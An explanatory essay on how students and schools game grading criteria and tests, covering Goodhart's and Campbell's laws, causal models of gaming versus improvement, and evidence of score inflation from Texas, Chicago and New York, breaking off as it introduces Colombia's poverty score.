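# How students who learn the grading criteria can game them, and how evaluators can keep grades informative

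## What goes wrong when a student knows how the work will be graded?

Grading is a way of judging something that the grader cannot observe directly. A history teacher who wants to know whether a pupil understands the French Revolution sets an essay and marks what is on the page. Examination boards, employers, hospital inspectors and the companies that train AI systems do much the same. They pick things they can observe, attach points to them, and treat the total as a sign of the quality they care about. This works tolerably well until the people or systems being assessed find out what earns points. They can then try to earn the points without developing the quality, which makes the grade less informative.

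### A rubric that counts words

Suppose a teacher has thirty essays to mark in one evening and uses a rubric, a written list of criteria with points attached. An essay earns one point for every hundred words, one for every linking word (such as "however" or "therefore"), and two for every quotation. The teacher wants to know the essay's *true quality*, which is how well the writer understands the subject and can argue about it, but cannot see it. Length, linking words and quotations are *features*, which anyone can count. The *scoring rule* is the formula that turns features into a grade. The resulting score is a *proxy*, a measure that stands in for true quality because it is easier to get.

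The rubric is crude but reasonable, because writers who know a lot tend to write more, connect their points and quote what they have read. In an invented example, an expert with unlimited time would put Ana's quality at 16 and Ben's at 10, and neither writer has seen the rubric. Ana hands in 700 words with five linking words and two quotations, which earns 7 + 5 + 4 = 16. Ben hands in 500 words with three linking words and one quotation, which earns 5 + 3 + 2 = 10, so both scores match the expert's.

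Then Ben gets hold of the rubric. In his next essay he repeats himself until he reaches 700 words, adds three more linking words and copies out two more quotations. He scores 7 + 6 + 6 = 19, though he understands the subject no better than before.

| | True quality | Score before Ben learns the rubric | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Ben | 10 | 10 | 19 |

Suppose a class has ten writers like Ana and twenty like Ben. If nobody knows the rubric, only the strong writers score 16 or more. If five of the weaker writers learn it, fifteen essays reach 16, and a third of those come from weak writers. If all twenty learn it, the whole class reaches 16, and that pass mark no longer distinguishes strong writers from weak ones. Prizes stop identifying the best writers even sooner. If there are five prizes for the five highest scores, five weaker writers can win them all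 with padded essays that score 19.

Ben's nine extra points differ from a teacher's ordinary marking mistakes because they don't average out. Suppose tiredness throws each mark off by about 3 points (a standard deviation of 3), as often up as down. Over ten essays, the error in a pupil's average shrinks to 3/√10, a little under one point, and marking more essays shrinks it further. But padding adds nine points to every essay Ben pads, so the average of ten padded essays is still nine points too high.

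A tired teacher's grading errors are random, but Ben seeks out the errors that help him. Of all the essays he could write in an evening, he looks for the one that scores best. This leads him to essays that the rule scores higher than they deserve, because those points take less work to earn. A rule can be right about nearly every existing essay and still fail badly on the essays people write once they know it.

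Ben need not be hostile to do any of this. He may sincerely think that the rubric describes good writing, or a tutor may have told him to quote more. He may never see the rubric and just repeat whatever preceded a rise in his marks. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, gives an even milder case. High-school grades correlate with success at college, and a student who picks easier classes gets higher grades, but the easier classes don't improve the student's success at college. That student needs to know only that the average counts. Raising a score by means that leave true quality unchanged, or lower it, is usually called *gaming*, though it is often harder than in Ben's case to say which kinds of preparation count as gaming.

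### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The problem is best known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In the classroom, the pattern is that good essays run long, and the pressure comes from giving points for length. Most people know the law in the wording of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997), from an article on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She had examinations in mind, which become worse at telling individuals apart the more everyone expects a good performance.

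Strathern's version is catchier than Goodhart's, but probably too strong. In the class where five weak writers have learned the rubric, strong writers are one third of the students but still earn two thirds of the high scores. The scores have become a worse measure but are still worth using, so Goodhart's "tend to" fits this case better.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, had arrived at a similar law a little earlier, with versions going back to 1969. He argued that the more decision-makers rely on a quantitative social indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity they wanted to monitor. Goodhart's sentence doesn't cover the distortion of the activity. In Ben's case, the teacher loses information, but Ben also spends an evening on padding that he could have spent reading.

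Campbell himself applied this to schools. He thought achievement tests were useful under "normal teaching aimed at general competence", but wrote that once scores become the goal of teaching, the tests stop being good indicators and also distort the teaching. His clearest example was an American experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors gave extra lessons to children who had fallen behind, and the contractors' pay depended on how much each pupil's test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to specific items on the final test. They defended this by arguing that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test, which is a reasonable reading of the contract.

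He also compared Chicago's vote counts with its census figures. The vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few, yet people trusted the census more, and Campbell thought they were right to. Jobs, money and power depended on the votes, while until recently hardly any political decision had depended on the census. On his account, the trouble starts with how people use a number, so a carefully guarded measure can be at greater risk than a sloppy one that nobody uses. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. It is good evidence that the pressure exists but reveals little about how large the effect usually is, which later research on school tests has tried to measure.

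### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Neither law explains how the collapse happens. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, proposed that at least four separate mechanisms are called Goodhart's law, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a simple model of each. In every model, an evaluator has a goal, G, that it cannot observe, so it uses a measure, M, for instance by admitting everyone whose M is above some cut-off.

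The simplest is *regressional* failure, where M is G plus random noise. Whoever comes top of an exam is probably good and probably also had a lucky day. Suppose quality and noise both follow a bell curve, the class average is 12, and half of the variance in marks is noise. Then a pupil who scores 18 has an expected quality of 15, only half as far above the average. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no choice of measure avoids this, because any inexact measure has some noise. Regressional failure does not depend on what the pupil knows about the grading.

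*Extremal* failure happens when M takes values far outside the range in which anyone checked it. Among essays of 300 to 800 words, the longer ones may well be better. A 5,000-word essay is more likely to come from a pupil who rambled, but a teacher who based the rubric on ordinary essays could not have learned this from them. Some pupils will hand in 5,000 words without knowing the rubric, but a pupil who knows that words earn points is much more likely to do so.

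In *causal* failure, the evaluator's own action breaks the link, which can happen without the pupils knowing. Manheim gives the example of seating. Pupils at the front of the class typically get better grades, but if a teacher moves the weakest pupils to the front, the pattern will probably disappear. Manheim and Garrabrant give a subtler example, in which two tests correlate partly because some pupils are good at taking tests in general. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, that shared cause changes, and scores on one test then become a weaker predictor of scores on the other.

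That leaves *adversarial* failure, in which someone other than the evaluator, with their own aims, acts on the measure. To illustrate this, Manheim changes the seating example so that the teacher announces that part of the grade will depend on where pupils sit. Pupils then have a new reason to want the front row, and the grade becomes a worse guide to what they have learned.

Ben's case belongs here too. Manheim and Garrabrant call his variety a "cobra effect", after the (possibly untrue) story that British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. In their model, the reward makes the agent want M in addition to whatever it already wanted. The agent then finds another cause of M that the evaluator had overlooked because it had never varied before. Padding fits this well because, as long as hardly anyone padded, the teacher could have studied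 years of old essays without finding any sign that repetition raises the score.

Of the four kinds of failure, only the adversarial kind depends on the student knowing the rule or guessing what earns points. A teacher who kept the rubric completely secret would still have to deal with the other three. Knowing the rule makes those worse too, because a student who games the grade often exploits them, for example by making the work extremely long. How a failure is classified also depends on the role of the person acting. If a teacher alters pupils' marks, the failure is causal when the teacher is the evaluator and adversarial when a school board is judging the teacher by those marks.

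*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to Garrabrant's original list, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category and that "regressional" does not seem to be what the original law was about. Both points look right. Regressional failure is ordinary luck combined with selection, while Goodhart was writing about what happens under pressure. The breadth of the adversarial category matters more here, because it includes nearly every trick that students can play on a scoring rule. To distinguish those tricks, we have to ask what students are able to do and what they must give up to do it.

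### Hackable tests

Paul Graham, co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, argues in *The Lesson to Unlearn* (2019) that diligent students normally tailor their work to how it will be graded, even though padding an essay to fit a leaked rubric sounds like misconduct. His example is a final exam in medieval history, a couple of days away. If the exam tested knowledge of medieval history, the best preparation would be to read the best books on the subject. Experienced students instead read the lecture notes and assigned texts, skip the interesting digressions, and look for facts precise enough to become exam questions. If the professor said that the Schism of 1378 had three causes, they learn those three, whether or not they were the real causes. Old exams narrow the search further, and since many professors reuse questions, some students see the actual exam questions in advance.

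Graham argues that tests are "hackable" because the people who write them have made little effort to prevent it, much as software is full of holes when its author never thought about security. He doesn't blame students, because employers, graduate schools and parents all judge them by their grades, and he doesn't really blame teachers, whose job is to teach. As a result, he writes, students "compete to maximize the difference between learning and getting good grades". That overstates it a little, since students try to get the best grade for their effort and the gap is a by-product. His evidence is limited to his memory of college and his experience with young founders, who kept asking him for the trick to raising money when the answer was to build a good company, though most people who have sat exams will recognise what he describes.

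The weak point in Graham's argument is his diagnosis that the situation is "simply the result of neglect", which suggests that more careful tests, or fewer of them, would mostly fix it. Tests are needed for two reasons that care can't remove. An employer doesn't know whether a graduate understands medieval history, but the graduate does. And the employer wants to hire only people who understand it, while the graduate wants the job either way. The employer would need no test if it could see understanding directly, and could just ask if both sides wanted the same outcome. When information is hidden and aims conflict, an imperfect test is the best anyone can do, and the people taking it will want to beat it.

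Graham's own examples fit this account better than they fit neglect. He says that students would not be tempted to hack tests if grades were only advice, like a coach's comments to an athlete. He is right, because an athlete wants the coach to find weaknesses. He also praises Lambda School, a coding school without grades, which uses tests only to decide whether a student can move on to the next stage. Students still want to move on, though, so they have less reason to game the tests, but still some.

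Critics of the essay also noticed that Y Combinator itself chooses startups by application form and a ten-minute interview, which is a form of test. Graham partly concedes this in a footnote, where he compares the people who pick startups to college admissions officers but says Y Combinator usually learns within a year or two whether it chose badly. This lets it check the proxy against something closer to true quality. Schools seldom can, and they may not even agree on what to check. Manheim lists life satisfaction, fitness for future jobs, intellectual curiosity and informed citizenship among the aims of education, and notes that these often conflict and take many years to show.

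Another of Graham's footnotes is more useful than his diagnosis. He writes that if the final exam were a long conversation with the professor, a student could prepare for it by reading good books on medieval history. On this view, much of the trouble comes from having to give the same test to many people. A student who reads those books to prepare for the conversation is also preparing for the criteria, but hardly anyone would call it gaming.

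## When is preparing for the criteria gaming, and when is it learning?

If Ben's padding is gaming but reading history books to prepare for a conversation with the professor isn't, then knowing the criteria or wanting the marks can't explain the difference.

### Seven kinds of test preparation

In *Measuring Up*, Koretz (2008) imagines a magazine publisher who wants interns with large vocabularies. The publisher can't test every word, so it tests 40 that some applicants will know and others won't. Just before the test, someone teaches each applicant those 40 words. Most applicants now score high, and those who listened to the lesson beat people who know far more words. The 40 words were a good sample of vocabulary until the lesson made them unrepresentative. Koretz calls the result *score inflation*, a rise in scores larger than the rise in what they are meant to measure.

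Koretz, a former schoolteacher who studies testing, sorts test preparation into seven kinds. He broadly accepts three of them: working more effectively (with better materials or methods), teaching more, and working harder. These help pupils learn more, and the gains also appear on other tests and outside school. But he doubts that depriving young children of recess works, and thinks too heavy a workload can put pupils off learning. He rejects cheating outright. The other three, *reallocation*, *alignment* and *coaching*, are disputed because each can produce real learning, inflated scores, or both.

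Reallocation means moving time and effort towards what the test covers. If pupils are weak at basic algebra, most people would want their teacher to spend longer on it, but that time has to be taken from something else. Suppose a course is half algebra and half geometry, while the test is 80% algebra. Pupils know 50% of each and score 50. The teacher shifts lessons until they know 70% of the algebra but only 40% of the geometry. Their score rises to 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 64, while their knowledge of the whole course rises from 50% to 55%, so only 5 of the 14 extra points reflect greater knowledge of the course. If their geometry had dropped to 30%, their score would still have risen by 12 points, but they would have known no more of the course overall.

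Alignment means matching both the test and the teaching to a set of published standards. Koretz thinks this is a form of reallocation, though many people believe it protects against score inflation. His reason is that the test is still a sample of the standards, so teachers can still neglect whatever it leaves out. Blazar and Pollard (2017), in *Does test preparation mean low quality instruction*, describe an open debate in which supporters of test-based accountability expect it to improve teaching, while critics fear that it encourages superficial and procedural lessons. The effect on teaching depends a lot on how teachers adapt.

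Coaching focuses on small details of the test. Spending a few minutes showing young children how to fill in bubbles on an answer sheet can make their scores more accurate, because some would otherwise lose marks for reasons unrelated to the subject. Training pupils to eliminate wrong answers in multiple-choice questions is different, because people rarely get a list of options outside school. It also does damage that reallocation doesn't. Applicants who learned the 40 words at least know those words, but pupils who "solve" equations by elimination know less about those equations than their scores suggest.

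For the disputed kinds of preparation, the name of the activity does little to show whether it is gaming or learning. Koretz relies on what he calls the acid test, which is whether the gains carry over to other measures of the subject and to the real world. That seems the right test, but it depends on results, and a teacher planning a lesson needs some idea beforehand of which activities will pass.

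### Changing a cause or changing a symptom

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, try to supply one by asking what the student's action causes. Their example is a software company that favours job applicants who have contributed to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and add to. Applicants respond by contributing more. Whether they become better programmers depends on which way an arrow points in a small diagram:

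- skill → contributions → hiring score
- contributions → skill, with a separate arrow from contributions → hiring score

In the top diagram, good programmers happen to contribute more, but extra contributions raise only the score. In the bottom one, people learn by contributing, so extra contributions raise both skill and score. Miller and colleagues call a response *improvement* if it raises true quality, and *gaming* if it changes the score but not the quality. For Ben, the arrows run from reading to understanding to quotations to the grade. A change affects only what comes later along the arrows, so copying out quotations raises his grade without improving his understanding.

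They apply the same idea to a whole scoring rule by comparing average quality before and after everyone responds to it. If average quality rises, the rule encourages improvement, and if not, they say it encourages gaming. This use of "gaming" is slightly odd, since it would also cover a rule that everyone ignored.

Evaluators don't have to score only the causes of quality. For example, a correct exam answer doesn't cause understanding, but exams get people to study because studying is often the easiest way to produce correct answers. In a simple numerical version of a model by Miller and colleagues, a student chooses an amount of extra study, a, and an increase in the exam mark, b, and gains b minus the effort required, ½(a² − ab + 1.25b²). The term −ab means that study makes extra marks easier to get. The student's best choice is then b = 1 and a = 0.5, so true quality rises by half a point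 although the rule scores only the mark. If the term were +ab instead, so that study made extra marks harder to get, the best choice would be a = −0.5, and quality would fall.

Their main result is that anyone who can reliably design incentives for improvement must already know, at least implicitly, the direction of cause and effect between people's features. The proof imagines a procedure that takes data on those features and on how hard each is to change, and either returns a rule that encourages improvement or reports that none exists. Suppose we ask it for a rule that raises skill when contributions take no effort to change and everything else is prohibitively hard to change. The procedure returns a rule if contributions cause skill (assuming that some change to a cause can always bring an improvement) and reports that none exists if skill causes contributions, so its answer reveals the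 direction of the link. Asking one such question per link is enough to determine the whole causal diagram.

Records of past behaviour generally aren't enough to tell whether a feature causes good results or only accompanies them. A teacher with ten thousand old essays can see that good ones contain more quotations, but not whether hunting for quotations helps a pupil understand. Common sense isn't always a good substitute. Rewarding employees for punctuality sounds like a way to raise productivity, but Miller and colleagues cite evidence that it doesn't. They say that identifying causes is possible but takes causal reasoning. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) concludes that designers have to make some assumptions about causes. For example, Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, in *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022), assume that the designer knows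 which features involve gaming and which involve improvement.

### When the evaluator's aims are the problem

All of this assumes that the evaluator is right about what counts as quality, but some evaluators want things they shouldn't. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019) make this assumption explicit in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, where they let the evaluator decide which kinds of effort are valuable.

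Laufer, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Evaluation*, describe law schools that offer students golf lessons. Golf has little to do with practising law, but partners at elite firms network over it, and in the paper's deliberately exaggerated version a firm uses golf to pick out applicants from affluent families. A talented student from a poor family takes the lessons and gets the job. By the causal definition she has gamed the interview, whether the quality in the diagram is legal ability or family background, because the lessons change neither. Yet few people outside the firm would think she had done anything wrong, since she is good at law and the lessons got her past an unfair barrier.

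Laufer and colleagues therefore add society as a third party. They ask whether a candidate can reach a given position, and whether that position passes the test, serves the evaluator, and serves society. They consider an evaluation good if it passes people exactly when doing so serves society. This standard also covers cases where nobody is trying to fool the grader, such as grade inflation. In a study of 200 American colleges that they cite, A grades rose from 15% of all letter grades in 1960 to 43% in 2009. Students like high grades, and universities like contented alumni and graduates who find jobs. The loss falls mainly on outsiders, such as employers, who can no longer tell which students excelled.

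Laufer and colleagues criticise the causal definition for keeping moral scrutiny on the person being assessed. That is fair, though Miller and colleagues acknowledge that "good" and "bad" in this field usually mean good and bad for whoever runs the system. I think the two sides disagree about blame, since they could agree on everything the golf lessons caused. The three-party view is also difficult to apply because "society" has no single set of aims, as Laufer and colleagues say themselves. Almost any student who dislikes an exam can call it unjust, and someone still has to judge whether the complaint has merit.

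### Four hard cases

If an examiner repeats questions from past papers, a student who memorises the answers is like the applicants who learned the 40 words. The answers may be real knowledge, but they are no longer a fair sample of the subject. If the questions change every year, working through old papers is hard to distinguish from ordinary practice and probably does build some understanding. An exam board that publishes its old papers presumably wants candidates to use them.

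Suppose an examiner likes essays that state a claim, raise an objection and answer it. Koretz would count lessons in this form as coaching, which could be as harmless as practice with the answer sheet. The causal question is whether writing this way teaches students to look for objections or only to produce a paragraph beginning "Some would argue". The examiner's aims matter too. If the form mainly shows who went to an expensive school, teaching it to other students looks a lot like giving them golf lessons.

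Students who retake a test can raise their scores without learning anything, because scores vary with the choice of questions, a bad night's sleep or an overheated room. If this error has a standard deviation of 3 points and only the best result counts, taking the test twice adds about 1.7 points on average, and taking it three times adds about 2.5. By the causal definition, that is gaming. But a student who was ill the first time gets a more accurate score from the retake, and averaging the two sittings would make everyone's score more accurate. The problem is the rule that keeps only the best result, which a testing company that charges for each sitting may have a financial reason to prefer.

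*Strategic Classification* (2015), which models grading as a game between an evaluator and the people it classifies, opens with the finding that pupils do better at school when their parents own more books. If a school used this for admissions, parents could fill an attic with books. If nobody reads them, this is clearly gaming. But a child might read some of them, and the correlation doesn't establish whether books themselves help children or are just more common in the homes of educated parents. It is also unclear why a school should favour children whose families own many books. A poor family that fills the attic to get past such a rule has at least part of the golfer's excuse.

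The causal definition works best on these cases, provided everyone agrees on the quality being measured. When people disagree about that quality, as with the essay form and the books, no diagram can determine whether the preparation is gaming or learning.

### The case for telling students the criteria

If some preparation is learning, an evaluator who hides the criteria may prevent learning as well as gaming. The most direct evidence comes from trials in which teachers share a rubric with students. *Using rubrics for formative purposes* (Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier meta-analysis of such trials. Across 21 studies, students with a rubric outperformed those without one by 0.45 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 67th percentile. Across 12 studies that measured progress from before to after, the advantage was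 0.38, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.02 (almost no effect) to 0.75 (a very large one).

The results also vary a lot between studies. In the main comparison, none of eleven likely explanations, including students' age and the number of criteria, clearly explained the variation. Jonsson and colleagues then compared 15 of the better studies in detail. In the successful ones, teachers explained the rubric and how to use it, and students produced some work, got feedback or assessed it themselves, and revised it. These practices plausibly helped, but the 15 studies differ in many ways and teachers often combine rubrics with other help, so the comparison can't isolate what made the difference.

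The education scholar Harry Torrance argues that explicit criteria lead students into surface strategies and "criteria compliance", and Royce Sadler argues that no list of criteria can capture what an expert sees in a whole piece of work. Jonsson and colleagues reply that these claims rest mainly on anecdote and personal experience. That's true, but a trial can easily miss compliance. If researchers mark both groups against a rubric that only one group has seen, Ben's jump from 10 to 19 counts as a success for sharing the criteria. A gain of 0.45 is encouraging evidence of learning only to the extent that the marks measure more than the shared criteria.

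Research on *washback*, the effect of a test on teaching and learning, points to a similar condition. Washback is helpful when preparing for the test amounts to teaching the curriculum, and harmful when teachers drop their goals to prepare for something narrower. Teachers respond differently to the same test, and a new test sometimes changes their lessons only superficially, so washback has no single effect size to compare with the one for rubrics.

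Publishing a rule can also help the evaluator. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) shows how students' responses can reveal which features matter. In its example, a university's records show that an applicant's school grades and the make of car the parents drive to the visit day both predict success. Suppose the two are on the same scale and have always matched. A formula based on grades, one based on cars and one that averages the two then make identical predictions, so the university can't use its records to distinguish between them.

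Now the university publishes the averaging formula, and a family that scores 5 on both measures rents a car that scores 8. The formula predicts that the student will perform at 6.5, but the student performs at 5. After enough such cases, the university refits the formula and lowers the weight on cars. If the student had instead raised their grades to 8, their performance would have risen to 8, and the university would have raised the weight on grades. By trying to get in, applicants have in effect run an experiment that shows which measure affects performance, which the old records couldn't show.

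Bechavod and colleagues prove that, in a simple model where each feature adds to quality separately, repeatedly refitting the formula recovers the true weight of every feature that enough people change. Refitting doesn't reliably estimate the weights of features that nobody changes, and it can get stuck as a result. Suppose one feature is worth 1 point and another 2, but the opening formula favours the first. Everyone works on the first, a common default sets the weight of the untested second feature to zero, and nobody ever has a reason to try it. Their remedy is to put a large weight on untested features for a while. This works in the model, but a university might struggle to explain to applicants why an untested feature counts for so much this year.

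The method also requires students to actually change the features being measured. Someone who cheats in an exam gets the mark without studying, so the result doesn't show whether studying helps. The evaluator must also eventually observe true quality, as a university roughly does when its students pass or fail their courses. A teacher who never sees pupils again after marking their essays may never find out which criteria were worth having, even after publishing the rubric every year.

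## How far have scores drifted from ability where the criteria were known?

Koretz's acid test is whether gains carry over to other measures of the subject. Researchers can check this with an *audit test*, a second test of the same subject that nobody had reason to prepare for. Pupils who have learned more maths should do better on both tests, while pupils who have mostly learned the official test will hardly improve on the audit. Suppose a school's average rises by 12 points on the official test and by 4 on a comparable audit test. About a third of the gain has carried over, and the other 8 points are an estimate of score inflation.

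That estimate depends on how good the audit test is. Two maths tests never cover quite the same maths, so some of the 8 points may be real learning that the audit test didn't measure. Pupils may also not try very hard on a test that doesn't count. Comparing changes over time helps with low effort, because if pupils try equally little on the audit test every year, all its scores are too low but the trend is still right.

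### A district that changed its test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third-graders in a large, poor American school district that had switched from one commercial multiple-choice test (Test C) to another (Test B). The district published each school's results as grade equivalents, where 3.7 is the level of an average pupil in the seventh month of third grade, about when these pupils took the test.

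| Year | Test | Median school's maths score |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Test C, in its last year as the official test | 4.25 |
| 1987 | Test B, in its first year as the official test | 3.7 |
| 1990 | Test B, in its fourth year | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Test C, which the researchers gave again | 3.8 |

By 1990 no school had a reason to prepare for Test C. The researchers gave it to 840 pupils in 36 schools, and the median school scored about four months lower than in 1986. On newer national norms, which make the result more comparable with Test B, the median was 3.7, six months below the official score.

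On tests unfamiliar to the schools, the median school scored 3.7 in both 1987 and 1990, while the official score rose by six months. The two tests use different scales, so the exact match is partly luck, but it is what we would expect if third-graders in 1990 knew about as much maths as those in 1987.

Roughly 750 pupils took both tests in 1990, so differences between groups of children can't explain the gap. In maths, the median pupil was at the 67th percentile nationally on Test B and the 51st on Test C. In vocabulary the figures were 48th and 35th, but in reading there was almost no gap. Official reading scores had risen by only a month since the switch, so they may not have been inflated much.

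Koretz and colleagues worried that pupils might not try hard on a test that didn't count, so a few weeks after the official Test B they gave another group a parallel form, with different questions of the same kind. Scores on the two forms differed by at most one month or two percentile points, which makes low effort an unlikely explanation. It also suggests that pupils had learned more than the answers to particular questions, since they could handle new ones as long as these resembled Test B's. However, practice from the official sitting could have hidden a small loss of effort.

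These were preliminary results from one grade in one district, and the researchers inferred what teachers were doing from the scores. A critique, *Source of Lake Wobegon*, objects that the district and the tests are unidentified. That is a weakness because outsiders can't repeat the comparison. But Koretz and colleagues had to promise confidentiality to get any district to take part, and one still pulled out weeks before testing because it feared being identified. Districts with badly inflated scores presumably had the most reason to refuse.

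### Texas and Chicago

In the 1990s, scores on Texas's state test, the TAAS, rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the test to graduate, and schools used the results to help evaluate teachers and principals. The state released the questions after each sitting, and the next year's test looked much like the last. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the TAAS with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test given to a sample of pupils, with no consequences for them or their teachers.

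Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP rose by 0.13 standard deviations for white pupils in Texas and by 0.15 for pupils of colour, about the same as in the rest of the country. Scores on the state's TAAS test rose about two to three times as much, by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations depending on the group. A gain of 0.13 moves an average pupil from the 50th to the 55th percentile of 1994 scores, and a gain of 0.31 moves that pupil to the 62nd.

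The two tests also showed different racial gaps. On NAEP, the reading gap between white and black fourth-graders in Texas was one standard deviation in 1998, slightly wider than four years earlier. On the TAAS, it was about half that size and shrinking quickly. Klein and colleagues suggest that schools with many poor and minority pupils may have drilled them harder for the TAAS. They also note that some strong pupils were already near the maximum score, which would narrow the gap artificially. But this ceiling would reduce TAAS gains, so it can't explain why they were so large.

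Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the TAAS. Schools that did well on one of these tests usually did well on the others, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 between school averages (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). The correlations between schools' averages on those tests and on the TAAS ran from −0.07 to 0.21. A parent comparing the 20 schools' TAAS averages would have learned almost nothing about how they did on the other tests. Individual pupils' scores on the TAAS and the other tests had moderate correlations of 0.42 to 0.53, so the TAAS still measured something about the children.

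Klein and colleagues are reluctant to generalise from the 20 schools, which all came from one part of Texas and were not a representative sample. Drilling is a plausible explanation, but they didn't observe lessons and so could not confirm it.

Chicago is a useful case because the stakes rose sharply at a known time. From 1996–97, pupils in grades three, six and eight had to reach a minimum score on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. Those who missed it went to summer school, and if they failed again they usually repeated the year. Schools where fewer than 15% of pupils reached the national norm in reading went on probation. Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, used pupils' records from before and after the change, and compared Chicago with other Midwestern cities without such a policy. He estimates that the policy raised maths scores by about 0.35 standard deviations and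 reading scores by 0.25.

Chicago pupils also took a state test. Their scores on it had been catching up with those of other Illinois cities before the policy began, and these scores didn't jump afterwards as those on the Iowa test did.

Individual questions on the Iowa test help explain the difference. In maths, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic skills, such as computation, but by only 1.7 on more complex ones, such as estimation and word problems. The Iowa test emphasised computation more than the state test did. In reading, after adjusting for difficulty, the share rose by 3.6 points on the first fifth of the questions and by 6.7 on the last fifth. Jacob takes this as a sign that pupils who once gave up near the end now had the stamina to keep going. If so, the old scores understated what pupils knew and the new ones are more accurate, but the rise overstates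 how much they learned.

Schools also placed more pupils in special education, where scores often didn't count, raising the share from 11.6% to 13.9%. Scores in science and social studies, which carried no stakes, rose only a quarter to a half as much as those in maths and reading. Cheating also increased, but Jacob cites an estimate that it explains an extremely small part of the gains.

The state test was an imperfect check on the Iowa scores because it was the test Chicago schools had worried about before the policy. Newspapers compared schools by its results, and from 1995 Illinois used it to put weak schools on a watch list. If the policy led teachers to shift their preparation to the Iowa test, state scores would have become less inflated as Iowa scores became more inflated, and real learning would look smaller than it was. The state scores that Jacob could compare also end in 1998,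 two years before his Iowa data end.

Researchers studied Koretz's district, Texas and Chicago partly because something looked unusual there, so these places may not be typical. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) cite a broader comparison of 26 states, where scores rose an average of 0.08 standard deviations more on state tests than on NAEP between 2003 and 2005. A gain of that size would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. The gap is modest for two years but could become large if it kept growing. Reardon and colleagues note that some of it may be real progress on material that NAEP doesn't cover.

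### Predictable questions

Teachers can shift class time towards what is tested only if they can guess what will be on the test. For example, if the same eight of the 40 skills on a syllabus carry half the points every year, a teacher who notices might spend half the year on those eight.

State tests had patterns of this kind. Holcombe, Jennings and Koretz (2013), in *The roots of score inflation*, looked for them in two states' tests. *“Teaching to the Test” in the NCLB Era* covers maths and reading tests from three states under No Child Left Behind, the 2002 federal law that made states judge schools by test scores. A few of the states' official standards typically accounted for a substantial share of the points, while others were never tested. Pupils did better on questions about standards that had carried more weight in earlier years, which suggests that teachers had noticed the pattern.

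This doesn't prove that teachers used old papers to decide what to teach, though. Examiners may return to certain skills because they matter most, and a good teacher who had never seen an old paper might spend more time on them too. The comparison also covers only questions within the same test, so it can't measure how much pupils lost elsewhere.

The tests are this predictable largely because officials want to compare this year's scores with last year's, which is easier if the tests are alike. Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, argues that the design features that make scores reliable also make coaching worthwhile for teachers. The similarity does little harm until officials use the same scores to judge teachers, as Campbell's law would predict.

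### Pupils near the pass mark

Pass marks also encourage teachers to focus on pupils who are close to passing. Suppose the pass mark is 60, three pupils are on course for 30, 58 and 85, and a teacher has time to raise one of them by 5 points. Only helping the pupil on 58 will change the school's pass rate. Neal and Schanzenbach (2007), in *Left Behind By Design*, describe this incentive in systems that count how many pupils are "proficient", and study it using the scores of Chicago fifth-graders. Teachers under such systems have little reason to give extra attention to pupils who are sure to pass or have almost no chance of passing soon.

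Jacob's Chicago results partly fit the idea that schools focus on pupils near the cutoff. Pupils needed to reach roughly the 20th percentile to move up a grade, and those who had previously scored between the 10th and 50th percentiles gained more than classmates outside that range. But the differences between schools were considerably larger than those between pupils. Weak schools seem to have responded mostly with schoolwide changes, perhaps because it is hard to change a maths curriculum for only the few pupils near the cutoff.

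In New York, pupils near a cut-off could also get help after the exam, because schools marked their own pupils' Regents Examinations, the state's high-school exit exams. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) shows that teachers systematically pushed scores just below important cut-offs over them. A 2016 version estimates that teachers inflated about 40% of the scores near the cut-offs (a much smaller share of all scores, since most pupils aren't near one). The tampering appeared to end soon after the state centralised marking, according to the Fordham Institute's *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation in New York*. It may have been a "cultural norm" to spare pupils the consequences of failing, so the teachers weren't necessarily trying to make themselves look good.

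Dee and colleagues used the reforms to estimate how the extra marks affected pupils. An inflated score raised the chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of taking advanced courses by roughly 10. They argue that the extra marks kept some weaker pupils from dropping out but gave stronger pupils less reason to master introductory material. These results apply only to pupils close to a cut-off, some of whom benefited considerably from an inaccurate grade.

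### The Colombian poverty score

Officials also score people to decide who gets public help, and in Colombia researchers could see what happened before and after the formula came out. In the 1990s, the government began a Census of the Poor. Interviewers asked families about their housing, utilities, education, income and household members, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families who scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance and, later, other benefits. The central government supplied the questionnaire and software, but each municipality conducted the interviews and processed the answers itself.

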